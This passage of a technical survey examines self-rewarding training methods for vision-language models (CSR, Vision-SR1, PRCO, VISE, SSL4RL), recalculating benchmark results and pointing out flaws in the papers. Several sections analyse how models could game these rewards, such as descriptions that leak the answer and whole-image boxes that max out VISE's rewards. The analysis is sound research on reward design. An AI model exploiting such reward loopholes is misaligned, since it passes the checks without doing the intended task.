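The printed formulas can't produce the rewards the paper reports. A cosine of 0.2617 would add about 23.6 to the reward of a single sentence, whereas complete answers in the first round average 0.4885 if chosen and 0.4551 if rejected. Without the factor of 100, one sentence would score between 0.24 and 0.34, and a four-sentence answer would score about 1 or more. CLIPScore, the metric Zhou and colleagues adopt, originally multiplied the cosine by 2.5. With that factor and an average over sentences, rewards near 0.5 would be plausible, but the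 paper does not describe such a step.

The released code does not settle the question, because it has no script that computes the image scores or combines them with the likelihoods. The release, *CSR_LLaVA_1.5_13b_1Iteration* from the account charlesdj, contains the 13-billion-parameter model after one round, about 12,000 prompts with their images, and a script for generating candidate answers.

In the script on Hugging Face, the lines that load CLIP are disabled, and the search ranks candidates only by a running total of the language model's own scores. With the default settings, it keeps the highest-ranked candidate and the two lowest. In this version, the image score can affect only the choice among completed answers, while the paper's algorithm uses it after every sentence. The script may not be the one used for the published results.

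The experiments also suggest that the printed scale is wrong. With the factor of 100 and $\lambda = 0.9$, a cosine difference of just over 0.001 outweighs the full range of the likelihood score, so CSR would rank answers almost exactly as CLIP alone would. But training with CLIP alone gave much worse results than CSR, as shown below. Unless the two experiments differed in some other way, the likelihood score must have had more influence than the formula allows.

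### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. They drew about 13,000 images and prompts from the detailed-description and complex-reasoning parts of LLaVA's instruction data, and reused them in every round. Fine-tuning took about 3.5 hours for the smaller model and 5 hours for the larger one on a single A100 GPU.

The table compares the untrained models with plain self-rewarding and with three rounds of CSR. The plain version is a simplified form of Yuan and colleagues' method, in which the model wrote two answers and was prompted to pick the better one. Lower scores are better only for CHAIR. The last two rows are recalculated from the published scores.

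| Measure | 7B untrained | 7B plain | 7B CSR | 13B untrained | 13B plain | 13B CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-s | 48.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 48.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| CHAIR-i | 14.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| POPE | 85.90 | 86.88 | 87.01 | 85.90 | 86.58 | 87.30 |
| LLaVA-W | 63.4 | 61.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 31.4 | 33.9 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 37.8 |
| MMBench | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 68.8 |
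| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 | 53.9 | 54.1 | 53.6 | 56.1 | 56.8 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| Average of all 12 measures | 66.61 | 70.27 | 72.09 | 68.08 | 69.43 | 71.95 |
| Average without CHAIR | 66.30 | 67.39 | 69.20 | 67.94 | 67.90 | 69.87 |

The full average also includes SEED-Bench and the two parts of MME, which are broad tests of visual understanding. It uses 100 minus the CHAIR score, so that higher is better, and divides the two MME scores by 16 and 4 respectively to bring them to a similar scale.

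For the 7-billion-parameter model, CSR raised the average by 5.48 points. Two of the 12 measures, the CHAIR scores, account for 56% of that gain, although both are computed from the same captions. The average gain on the other 10 measures is 2.91 points. For the larger model, CHAIR accounts for 58% of the gain.

On the smaller model, plain self-rewarding gained two thirds as much as CSR in total, but about three quarters of its gain came from CHAIR. Excluding CHAIR scores, plain self-rewarding raised the smaller model's average by only 1.1 points and left the larger model's unchanged, while CSR raised them by 2.9 and 1.9 points. CSR's advantage is therefore clearer on the other benchmarks than on the hallucination scores.

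The largest difference between the two methods is on LLaVA-W, where plain self-rewarding lowered both models' scores and CSR raised them. That benchmark has only 60 questions about 24 images, and GPT-4 grades the answers. The CHAIR comparison is also small, with 500 images. If the two sets of captions were independent, a 3-point difference, such as 24.0 versus 21.0, would be well within the expected sampling error, but the larger model's 9-point difference would not. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a rerun of CLIP-guided decoding on the standard set of 5,000 examples instead of 500, which would reduce this error.

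Shorter captions don't explain the fall in CHAIR, since the smaller model's captions became only about 6% shorter over three rounds and the larger model's became 20% longer. But CHAIR doesn't penalise a caption for leaving objects out, so a model can improve its score by naming fewer objects and writing more about the mood of the scene. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward guided Decoding* (2025) treats this as a trade-off, with one reward for avoiding false objects and another for covering real ones. CSR's results don't include a measure of how many of the real objects the captions mention.

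The models got only slightly better at saying whether an object is present. CHAIR-s fell by more than half for the smaller model, while POPE rose by about one point. Training seems to have changed what the model mentions more than what it can recognise, which is still useful for someone reading the captions.

Zhou and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from an earlier paper of theirs. The untrained scores agree with the LLaVA-1.5 scores published with InternVL, another family of open vision-language models, but this doesn't show that the team tested the untrained and trained models under identical conditions. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, plain self-rewarding and CSR both gained about 4 points on the smaller model, and three earlier preference-training methods gained between 2.6 and 4.2 points. Since such different methods all improved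 the score, part of the gain may come from a difference in testing.

Those earlier methods used preferences from people or from other models. RLHF-V, which uses human corrections of hallucinated passages, reached a CHAIR-s of 29.7 on the smaller model, compared with 26.6 for CSR after one round and 21.0 after three. Zhou and colleagues argue that self-made pairs are more useful because outside edits are too easy to recognise. In a sample of 500, LLaVA-1.5 assigned lower probabilities to rejected answers edited by GPT-4 than to rejected answers it had written itself. But the methods also differ in their data and number of rounds, so the gap in CHAIR-s can't be attributed to the source of the preferences alone.

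Three rounds of the method also raised the average score of VILA, another 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, from 70.29 to 72.66. Most of the gain came from MM-Vet, VizWiz, LLaVA-W and ScienceQA, while CHAIR-s fell only from 31.0 to 28.0.

### Five rounds of training

Although the paper's section on limitations mentions only three rounds, its tables cover five. All averages below are recalculated from those tables.

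| Round | 7B average | 7B without CHAIR | 7B CHAIR-s | 13B average | 13B without CHAIR | 13B CHAIR-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.61 | 66.30 | 48.8 | 68.08 | 67.94 | 48.3 |
| 1 | 71.02 | 68.60 | 26.6 | 71.00 | 69.70 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 71.74 | 69.00 | 23.0 | 70.97 | 69.55 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 72.09 | 69.20 | 21.0 | 71.95 | 69.87 | 28.0 |
| 4 | 72.24 | 69.17 | 19.0 | 71.78 | 69.62 | 27.4 |
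| 5 | 72.39 | 69.24 | 18.3 | 71.73 | 69.60 | 28.0 |

About three quarters of the smaller model's five-round gain came in the first round. After the third round, its average rose only because its CHAIR scores kept improving. Apart from its CHAIR scores, the larger model hardly changed after the first round.

These averages also explain one inconsistency in the paper. Zhou and colleagues' main results are for three rounds, but their ablation gives CSR's five-round average for the smaller model, 72.39. For the larger model, the ablation gives the three-round average, 71.95. Each is the highest of that model's five averages. They also report overall improvements of 7.62% and 5.25%, but the three-round averages imply 8.2% and 5.7%. The same calculation reproduces their figure of 3.37% for VILA, so the other two percentages may come from an earlier version of the results.

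Neither model collapsed, which fits the frozen-judge experiments in the previous section, since CLIP's weights never change. But CLIP's scoring errors also stay the same, and repeated training on the same images gives the model more chances to learn them.

The rewards can't show whether the labels stayed accurate. The average reward of chosen answers rose from 0.4885 in the first round to 0.5066 in the fifth, but those answers were chosen using the same formula. The gap between chosen and rejected answers narrowed from 0.033 to 0.025 after one round and then stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues interpret the narrower gap as harder and therefore more useful practice. It could also mean more labelling mistakes, because a small error in either score can reverse a close ranking. Checking the labels on a sample of pairs against an oracle in each round would distinguish the two explanations.

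### What each score contributes

The team also trained the models with each score alone and, for the smaller model, varied the weight $\lambda$. The averages for weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are recalculated from the individual scores after three rounds. The paper doesn't state the number of rounds for the two single-score versions.

| Weight on the image score | 7B average | 13B average |
|---|---|---|
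| 0 (likelihood only) | 68.46 | 68.12 |
| 0.1 | 69.31 | – |
| 0.5 | 70.77 | – |
| 0.9 | 72.09 | 71.95 |
| 1 (CLIP only) | 67.49 | 69.23 |

Increasing the weight on the image up to 0.9 improved results. CHAIR-s fell from 40.8 at a weight of 0.1 to 28.2 at 0.5 and 21.0 at 0.9, while LLaVA-W rose from 66.7 to 71.1. Most other scores changed little, and CHAIR accounts for 72% of the rise in the average between weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

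Reducing the likelihood score's weight from 0.1 to 0 then lowered the smaller model's average by 4.6 points, to just 0.9 points above the untrained model. The likelihood score may act as a check on fluency, since a list of nouns can match an image well without being a good answer. But such a large effect from a small weight is surprising, and Zhou and colleagues report only one figure for each setting. Testing image-score weights between 0.9 and 1, and repeating the runs, would show whether the drop is real.

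Plain self-rewarding, which asks the model which answer is better, also beat the versions that used likelihood alone or CLIP alone. It averaged 70.27 and 69.43 for the two models. The model receives the image when it judges, which makes this result less surprising, although plain self-rewarding has no outside check against the image.

CSR adds a visual constraint, but it also replaces prompted judgement with likelihood and uses a different search, so its advantage over plain self-rewarding reflects all three changes. An obvious further experiment would combine prompted judgement with the CLIP score.

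### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhou and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified model in which images, questions and answers are all vectors of continuous numbers. The correct answer depends on the image $x_v$ and the question $x_t$ through two fixed matrices:

$$y_{\text{truth}} = V_1^* x_v + V_2^* x_t + \epsilon$$

The term $\epsilon$ is random noise. The model's answers vary around $V_1 x_v + V_2 x_t$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are its own learned matrices. The likelihood score is the negative squared distance from this centre, so an answer at the centre scores highest. The image score measures how far the answer points in the directions that CLIP extracts from the image. The theory assumes unlimited data, so CLIP recovers these directions exactly, apart from noise in the image.

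The theorem also assumes that the correct answer depends much more on the image than on the question, and that the model is dominated by its language prior, so its answer depends much more on the question than on the image. Under these and the earlier assumptions, some positive weight on the image score gives a lower expected error after one update than zero weight.

The statement reverses the meaning of $\lambda$. In the method, $\lambda$ is the weight on the image score, but in the theorem $\lambda = 1$ means that the image score has no weight. Someone who applied the method's definition to the theorem would conclude that adding some likelihood improves on CLIP alone. To avoid this confusion, let $\mu$ be the weight on the likelihood score, so that CSR uses $\mu = 0.1$. The answer with the highest combined reward is

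$$y_w = V_1 x_v + V_2 x_t + \frac{1-\mu}{2\mu}\,U_1 U_1^\top x_v$$

The last term adds the part of the image that CLIP captures. The columns of $U_1$ are CLIP's image directions. DPO moves the model towards $y_w$, so the next model depends more on the image. The printed proof leaves out the 2 in the denominator, but this doesn't affect the conclusion because the weight is free to vary.

A scalar example shows the effect. Let $x_v$ and $x_t$ be independent with variance 1, let the correct answer be $x_v + 0.1x_t$, and let the model answer $x_t$. The theorem measures error after multiplying the model's answer by the best constant. No constant can recover $x_v$ from $x_t$, so the error is 1. With $\mu = 0.1$, the chosen answer becomes $x_t + 4.5x_v$. The best constant is then about 0.216, which gives an error of about 0.014.

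The result follows largely from the assumptions. If the model neglects the image, the image determines the answer and CLIP measures the image correctly, then adding CLIP's signal must help. The proof directly covers only $V_1 = 0$, where the model ignores the image entirely, and extends the result to nearby cases by continuity. It also encodes the answer with the image matrix $U_1$, although the theorem defines the image score with the text matrix $U_2$, so it needs an extra assumption that the two can be exchanged.

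The simplified model also doesn't predict the ablation result. In the single-number example, the error stays at about 0.01 even as the weight on likelihood approaches zero, whereas removing the likelihood score from CSR eliminated most of the gain. Because the theorem covers only one update, it can't show that labels remain accurate over repeated rounds.

### What CLIP can't check

Although CLIP is an outside model, it isn't fully independent of the model that CSR trains. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder, and Zhou and colleagues chose their scoring CLIP model to match that encoder. If the encoder loses a small detail, the detail is missing both when LLaVA writes and when CLIP scores the answer. MMVP, the test of visual detail mentioned earlier, is built from pairs of images that differ visibly but have almost identical CLIP vectors. Swapping one image in such a pair for the other would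 barely change the image score.

The text side is more independent, because CLIP has its own text encoder and doesn't share the language model's biases about which word comes next. This probably explains why the CLIP score can catch a toaster that the language model added to a kitchen only because toasters are common in descriptions of kitchens. However, the score uses less information about the image than LLaVA does. LLaVA receives a separate vector for each small patch of the image, whereas the CLIP score uses a single vector for the whole image.

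CLIP is generally good at recognising prominent objects in an image, but researchers have found it weak on counting, relations and negation. One possible explanation is that its training loss teaches it to pick the right text for an image from a batch. The other texts usually describe quite different scenes, so recognising the main objects is enough.

- Counting: "three stripes" and "four stripes" are close in meaning, and few of the competing texts in a batch differ only in a number.
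- Relations: "a truck behind a bus" and "a bus behind a truck" name the same objects, so their scores are often nearly the same.
- Negation: people rarely write captions about what an image lacks. "There is no clock" contains the word "clock", and its score can resemble that of "there is a clock".

These weaknesses can affect the label in the earlier example of the four-stripe shoe, where the false count had a likelihood of 0.665 and the true count 0.19. With plain cosines and $\lambda = 0.9$, the true count scores higher only if its cosine is about 0.053 higher. On CLIP's own scale, that difference would make the true sentence roughly 200 times more probable as a match than the false one. CLIP is unlikely to distinguish three stripes from four that confidently. If web captions often describe the brand by its three stripes, CLIP may even score the false sentence higher.

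Text inside an image can also distort CLIP's scores. A photograph of a cat with the word "horse" printed on it may score higher for "horse" than for "cat". If the vision-language model makes the same mistake, the check against the image won't catch it.

The benchmarks that improved most don't test these weaknesses much. CHAIR checks only for common objects, which is close to what CLIP does best. Its images also come from MSCOCO, as do the training images. Scores on GQA, which also tests relations, rose by only 0.3 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one. This pattern fits a constraint that mostly checks whether objects are present.

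### Later evidence on CLIP as a judge

A search in October 2026 found no independent group that had rerun CSR's full training loop. Some later work tests CSR's main component in other settings.

*Scaling Inference Time Search with Vision Value Model* (2025), which shares an author with CSR, compares two ways of choosing sentences while a model writes. One picks the sentence with the highest CLIP score. The other uses a trained model, VisVM, to predict how well the sentences that follow will also match the image. GPT and human raters both judged VisVM's descriptions better. In the example with the cosine of 0.2617, CLIP scored the second of three sentences highest, but VisVM chose the third because the second was likely to lead to hallucinations later. CSR adds up scores over the whole answer, so it can penalise such hallucinations once the model has written them. But its sentence-level search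 still selects candidates by their rewards so far, so it can discard an opening that would have led to a better answer.

CLIP rewards remain in use. Hugging Face's *Re3Cap-CLIP-LLaVA1.5-7B*, a 2026 version of the same 7-billion-parameter model, learned to write captions through GRPO with CLIP similarity as the reward. Its developers added two components that together identify hallucinations and omissions, which a single similarity score can't do.

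## Checking a description by answering without the image

CLIP compares a sentence with the image as a whole, so it often misses a wrong number or relation. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a description contains enough information to answer a question. In its method, Vision-SR1, the model describes the image, then tries to answer the question from that description alone. The description earns a reward if the answer is right.

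Every training question comes with a correct answer from a public dataset, and Vision-SR1 uses it to check both the normal answer and the one given without the image. Only the reward for the description is self-made, since nobody has to write or grade a description. Because the method relies on known answers, it is much less exposed to label drift than majority voting, but it can't train on images without answered questions.

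### The two passes and their rewards

In the image pass, the model receives the image $i$ and the question $q$, and writes a description $c$, its reasoning and an answer $a$. In the text-only pass, it receives only $q$ and $c$, and gives an answer $\hat{a}$. With $a^*$ as the known answer, the reward for the description is

$$r_{\text{visual}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{a} = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

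The answer from the image pass earns $r_{\text{ans}}$, which is 1 if $a = a^*$ and 0 otherwise. A program also checks that the response has the required layout, which gives $r_{\text{fmt}}$. In the original version, the total is

$$r = r_{\text{visual}} + r_{\text{ans}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{fmt}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold 40 umbrellas in March, 65 in April and 30 in May. The question is how many more it sold in April than in March, so the known answer is 25. Three possible descriptions would fare as follows.

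| Description | Answer without the image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The bars show 40 umbrellas in March, 65 in April and 30 in May. | 25 | 1 |
| The chart shows umbrella sales by month, with April the highest. | A guess, probably wrong | 0 |
| April's sales were 25 umbrellas higher than March's. | 25 | 1 |

The reward can separate the sufficient description from the vague one, as intended, but not from the last one, which states the answer without reporting any sales figures.

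### Why the rewards have separate advantages

Adding the rewards together hides which part of a response was at fault. A response with a good description and a wrong answer gets the same total as one with a poor description and a right answer. The version presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, therefore computes the GRPO advantages for the two rewards separately and adds the resulting terms of the loss. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the advantages of response $k$ are

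$$A^{\text{visual}}_k = r^{\text{visual}}_k - \text{mean}(r^{\text{visual}}), \qquad A^{\text{ans}}_k = r^{\text{ans}}_k - \text{mean}(r^{\text{ans}})$$

where each mean covers the group of responses to one question. In this example, four responses cover all the combinations:

| Description reward | Answer reward | Advantage of the sum | Separate advantages (description, answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
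| 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

With summed rewards, the model learns nothing from the two mixed responses. With separate advantages, training can encourage the good description in the second row while discouraging the reasoning that followed it. This works only if the two advantages apply to different tokens. If both applied to the whole response, their sum would equal the advantage from summed rewards, apart from any effect of dividing by separate standard deviations.

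The formula printed in the revised paper applies the description's advantage to the tokens of the text-only pass, which contain the second round of reasoning and its answer. That would train the model to reason from descriptions, not to write better ones. The formula therefore conflicts with the explanation, which the code may well follow.

### Training and results

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the revised paper adds the 7-billion-parameter MiMo-VL. The roughly 47,000 training examples cover mathematics (30.5%), science (30%) and general visual questions, such as those that require reading charts and maps (39.5%). Reinforcement learning ran for 200 steps.

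Before that, the Qwen models went through supervised training on about 9,000 responses written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the smaller model first learned from a larger one. The team kept only responses with correct final answers. If a response included a description, Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had to reach the answer from that description alone.

The original paper gives these average scores over eight benchmarks. Vision-R1, an earlier method that Li and colleagues retrained on their own data, rewards only answers and format.

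| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Supervised training only | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Vision-R1, no separate description | 50.6 | 57.4 |
| Vision-SR1 without the description reward | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Vision-SR1 | 52.9 | 58.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the supervised stage. The description reward added 1.4 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one. It raised the larger model's score from 66.4 to 69.8 on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions designed to expose hallucinations, but lowered the same model's MM-Vet score by 2.2 points.

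A later ablation on seven benchmarks compares the full method with a reduced one. The full method scored higher by an average of 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. The reduced method lacks both the description reward and the separate advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. About 60% of the larger model's gain comes from VisNumBench, a test of estimating quantities, where the score rose from 35.7 to 43.5. On MMMU-Pro, a hard test of college-level knowledge, the full method scored 40.7 and the reduced one 42.8. The original paper reported 49.1 for the full method on the same test, so scores from the two versions of the paper aren't comparable.

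Another group's measurements suggest that the total improvement is smaller than the table implies. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, tested the published Vision-SR1 models on eight reasoning benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.93, compared with 42.45 for the untrained model and 45.46 for one they trained with ordinary GRPO on other data. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the same three averages were 38.81, 34.88 and 37.97. Part of the difference between the two papers may come from the low starting scores reported by Li and colleagues, who put the untrained 7-billion-parameter model at 33.5 on MMMU, about 16 points below Xu and colleagues' measurement.

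Training on images can weaken a model's reasoning about text, and Vision-SR1 limited this loss. On MATH-500, a text-only mathematics test, the larger model's score fell from 73.4 to 70.8 with Vision-SR1 and to 68.2 with Vision-R1. A plausible reason is that Vision-SR1 gives the model practice at answering from descriptions without the image.

The revised paper reports that the text-only pass increases training time from 10.5 to 13 hours, or about 24%, but its statements about the overhead are inconsistent. It also gives these times for 20 steps, although the training runs lasted 200.

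### When the description contains the answer

This reward favors descriptions that state the answer, because the text-only pass then needs no reasoning and rarely goes wrong. In the umbrella example, a model that reads the bars correctly might still make a subtraction error in the text-only pass. Stating "25 higher" removes that risk, so over many samples such descriptions would receive more reward than ones that report the sales figures. The incentive is limited because a wrong answer receives no reward and the model has to work out the answer before it begins its written reasoning, though it can often do that on easy questions.

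Miao and colleagues call this a key failure mode and add a check for it in PRCO, a method that also uses one model to describe and to answer. A separate language model receives the question and the description, and judges whether the description gives the answer away. The reward is

$$r_{\text{desc}} = (1 - \ell)\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} V(\hat{a}_g, a^*)$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the checker finds a leak and 0 otherwise, and $V$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The average covers $G = 8$ answers based on the same description, so a single lucky guess matters less than in Vision-SR1, whose formula uses one answer.

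The checker requires another outside model, and for some questions it has no clear right way to judge a description. If the question were how many umbrellas the shop sold in April, every sufficient description would include the answer, 65. A strict checker would penalise descriptions for reporting the image accurately, while a lenient one would miss leaked answers on questions that require reasoning. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can add noise.

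PRCO hides the image from the answering role only for the first 40 of 200 training steps. The team found that a model given both the image and the description too early tends to ignore the description. The image returns after this warm-up because some information is hard to put into words. PRCO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 42.45 to 49.63. The score reached only 47.16 without the warm-up and 48.19 without training on the descriptions. Rewarding descriptions therefore added about 1.4 points, close to the gain in Vision-SR1, and most of the rest came from training on known answers.

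The PRCO results also suggest that rewarding answers alone does little to improve perception. Miao and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to classify mistakes on the We-Math benchmark and found that ordinary GRPO reduced perception errors by 7.6%, while PRCO reduced them by 39.2%.

### Questions that need no image, and false details

The text-only pass can also succeed with a useless description if the model can answer from its language prior. For example, a well-read person may be able to answer a science question without its diagram. If this happens for every description in a group, the question has no effect on the descriptions. Questions that the model guesses correctly only some of the time are a harder problem. With four options, random guessing would reward a quarter of the insufficient descriptions, and GRPO would treat those as better than the rest.

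The filter that Li and colleagues use for the supervised examples has the same weakness, though they describe it as guaranteeing no false positives. It accepts a description whenever the verifying model reaches the right answer, even if the model would have reached it without the description. Asking each question without a description, and dropping those the model still answers correctly, would remove many of these cases.

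The reward doesn't penalize false details that don't affect the answer. If the description of the umbrella chart gave May's sales as 55 instead of 30, the text-only answer would still be 25, so the description would earn full reward. Training would then make its wording more likely, including the false figure. HallusionBench doesn't measure this problem because it checks yes-or-no answers, and the benchmark results don't include a count of false statements in the descriptions.

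The test can also reject accurate descriptions. Texture, page layout and exact geometry are hard to convey in a short text, as Miao and colleagues point out, so the model may need the image to answer even after describing it correctly.

To measure how often the model answers correctly without an adequate description, Li and colleagues introduce the language shortcut rate:

$$\text{LSR} = \frac{\text{number of questions with an insufficient description and a correct answer}}{\text{number of all questions}}$$

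A description counts as sufficient if Gemini 2.5 Flash can use it to answer the question correctly. The original paper reports an average rate of 6.7% with the description reward and 7.9% without it for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 5.6% and 7.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

These averages give little support to the claim that the reward reduces shortcuts. Two of the eight columns seem to list rates as fractions, such as 0.07, while the others use percentages. When those two are converted to percentages, the smaller model averages 7.9% with the reward and 7.7% without it. The larger model's improvement comes entirely from MathVerse, a set of diagram problems, where its rate is 4.7% with the reward and 15.5% without it. On the other seven benchmarks, it averages 9.1% with or without the reward. In the revised paper, the rates listed for the larger model average about 8.7% in both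 cases.

It is also an imperfect measure of them. The model can refer to the image throughout the image pass, so a correct answer after a thin description may still come from the image. An answer leaked in the description has the opposite effect, because Gemini finds it there and counts the description as sufficient.

### Making the reward depend on the image without known answers

In *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026) present VISE, a method intended to work without known answers. It changes the image in a known way and rewards the model if its output changes accordingly. EvoLMM, from an overlapping team, instead rewards agreement among a model's answers. Venkatraman and colleagues argue that such agreement can come from the language prior, so it doesn't show that the model used the visual tokens, the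 vectors through which the language model receives the image.

Each training step works as follows.

1. The model receives an unlabelled photograph and names a prominent object, such as "the red car in the center".
2. It gives the coordinates of a box around that object.
3. A program shifts, rotates, crops or mirrors the photograph, and the model locates the same object again.
4. The program blurs the part of the original photograph inside the first box. The model then judges whether the object is clearly visible in the original and in the blurred copy.

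The geometric reward compares the box from step 3 with the position where the first box should be after the transformation. If $B_{\text{proj}}$ is the expected box and $B_{\text{new}}$ the predicted one, the reward is

$$R_{\text{geo}} = \frac{\text{GIoU}(B_{\text{proj}}, B_{\text{new}}) + 1}{2}, \qquad \text{GIoU} = \frac{|B_{\text{proj}} \cap B_{\text{new}}|}{|B_{\text{proj}} \cup B_{\text{new}}|} - \frac{|C| - |B_{\text{proj}} \cup B_{\text{new}}|}{|C|}$$

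$C$ is the smallest upright box that contains both boxes, and the bars denote area. Suppose an object spans 200 to 400 on a horizontal scale of 1,000. After mirroring, it should span 600 to 800. If the model predicts 650 to 850 with the correct height, GIoU is 0.6 and the reward is 0.8. If it repeats the old position, the boxes don't overlap, so GIoU is −0.33 and the reward is 0.33.

The blurring reward, $R_{\text{sem}}$, is 1 if the model classifies the object as visible in the original but not in the blurred copy, and 0 otherwise. A model that outputs "yes" both times because cars are common in street scenes gets a reward of 0. The total reward is $0.5R_{\text{geo}} + 0.5R_{\text{sem}}$, and training makes the predicted box more likely when this total exceeds its recent average. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The image encoder stays frozen, so training changes only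 how the rest of the model uses the encoder's output.

VISE needs people to choose the photographs, write the prompts and design the transformations, and it needs a program to apply the transformations and compare the boxes. It doesn't need answers, captions or a separate reward model.

### What VISE gained

The main experiments used 4,000 unlabelled MSCOCO photographs and Qwen3-VL models of four sizes. In the table below, CIDEr measures how closely a caption's phrases match those in human-written captions. Higher scores are better on every metric except CHAIR-i.

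| Model | CIDEr on MSCOCO | CHAIR-i | POPE accuracy | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 21.54 → 38.39 | 13.21 → 8.21 | 89.01 → 90.03 | 79.42 → 83.61 |
| 4B | 27.35 → 39.65 | 12.91 → 11.90 | 89.73 → 89.86 | 87.51 → 90.04 |
| 8B | 29.01 → 38.49 | 11.20 → 10.84 | 89.91 → 90.32 | 90.88 → 92.81 |
| 32B | 33.45 → 42.17 | 10.85 → 10.42 | 90.35 → 90.81 | 95.68 → 96.21 |

Hallucination fell substantially only in the smallest model. Caption scores rose at every size, but part of the gain in CIDEr may come from a change of style, since CIDEr also depends on length and phrasing. For the 2-billion-parameter model, METEOR, another measure of overlap with human captions, rose only from 26.31 to 27.42. Over three runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains on CIDEr and ScienceQA were clearly larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on POPE was smaller.

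The blurring reward accounted for most of the improvement. On its own, it raised the smallest model's CIDEr by 13.99 points and lowered CHAIR-i by 4.15, compared with 4.83 and 1.35 for the geometric reward. Random rewards left CIDEr at 21.38, so training on these photographs isn't enough by itself. But random rewards don't push the model in any consistent direction, so rewarding only the format of the boxes would be a stricter control. It would show whether practice at short, precise outputs also changes the captions.

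EvoLMM raised the same 2-billion-parameter model's ScienceQA score by 3.59 points but lowered its POPE accuracy by 1.42 and its CIDEr score by 0.70. This fits the argument that agreement among answers doesn't improve perception. However, EvoLMM trains on charts and diagrams, while VISE trains on everyday photographs, which are closer to the captioning tests. Training both on the same images would separate the effect of the reward from that of the data.

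Venkatraman and colleagues also measured how much attention the model gives to visual tokens while it generates text. Over 100 photographs, the average share rose by 2.84% in the 2-billion-parameter model and 2.56% in the 4-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle and later layers. They conclude that increasing this attention is both necessary and sufficient for broad gains. But the measurements show only that attention and scores rose together. Testing the claim would require changing attention directly, and the reward contains no term for attention.

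Training the smallest model took 16 hours on eight GPUs, and the team reports that VISE converged about twice as fast as methods such as EvoLMM.

### Boxes that satisfy both tests

A model could get full marks on both VISE rewards without locating anything. A box around the whole photograph stays the same after mirroring, so the geometric reward is 1. Blurring that box hides the object, so the blurring reward is also 1. Venkatraman and colleagues recognise that a model could exploit the geometric reward with large boxes and rely on the blurring reward to prevent this, but the blurring reward doesn't penalise oversized boxes. The improved benchmark scores make a complete collapse into such boxes unlikely. Tracking box size during training would show whether the boxes grew.

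Even with accurate boxes, VISE checks only whether the model can find a prominent object and detect when it disappears. The model could name the four-stripe shoe, locate it in both views and correctly report that the blur hides it, yet still count three stripes. Vision-SR1 would normally withhold the reward from a description with three stripes, but only because someone supplied the correct count.

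## Rewards computed from the image or by a program

VISE can reward a box without a known answer because a program moved the object and can compute its new position. Other methods build whole training tasks on this idea. They change an image so that the right answer is known in advance, then ask the model about the change. These labels can't drift with the model's judgments because the model has no part in making them. But a program can construct only certain kinds of questions this way, and methods that get closer to ordinary questions must again take some of their facts from the model.

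### A question with a built-in answer

Suppose a program takes a photograph of a dog on a lawn, picks 90 degrees at random from 0, 90, 180 and 270, and turns the picture anticlockwise by that angle. The model receives the turned picture and has to name the angle. With $y$ as the program's angle and $\hat{y}$ as the model's answer, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

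If the correct answer is 90 and a model's five sampled answers are one 90 and four 270s, majority voting would reward the four wrong answers. With the program's label, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.5.

Some pictures, such as coins photographed from above, look equally natural at all four angles, so the model can only guess. These pictures waste training time, but on average they don't favour any particular wrong answer, because the program picks the angle at random.

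### Which puzzles help with ordinary questions

Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SSL4RL*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on four puzzles, usually one at a time:

- Rotation: name the angle, as in the example above.
- Jigsaw: work out how a program has shuffled the four quarters of an image.
- Position: identify which quarter of the image a patch comes from.
- Contrastive: decide whether two altered views come from the same image.

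Vision researchers had long used such tasks to train image encoders without labels. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of ordinary multiple-choice questions, MMBench and SEED-Bench, and on choosing the correct name for an ImageNet picture from 200 options.

| Training puzzle | MMBench | SEED-Bench | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.99 | 60.83 | 57.10 |
| Rotation | 80.38 | 69.10 | 58.48 |
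| Jigsaw | 77.82 | 67.67 | 60.80 |
| Position | 80.08 | 69.77 | 67.14 |
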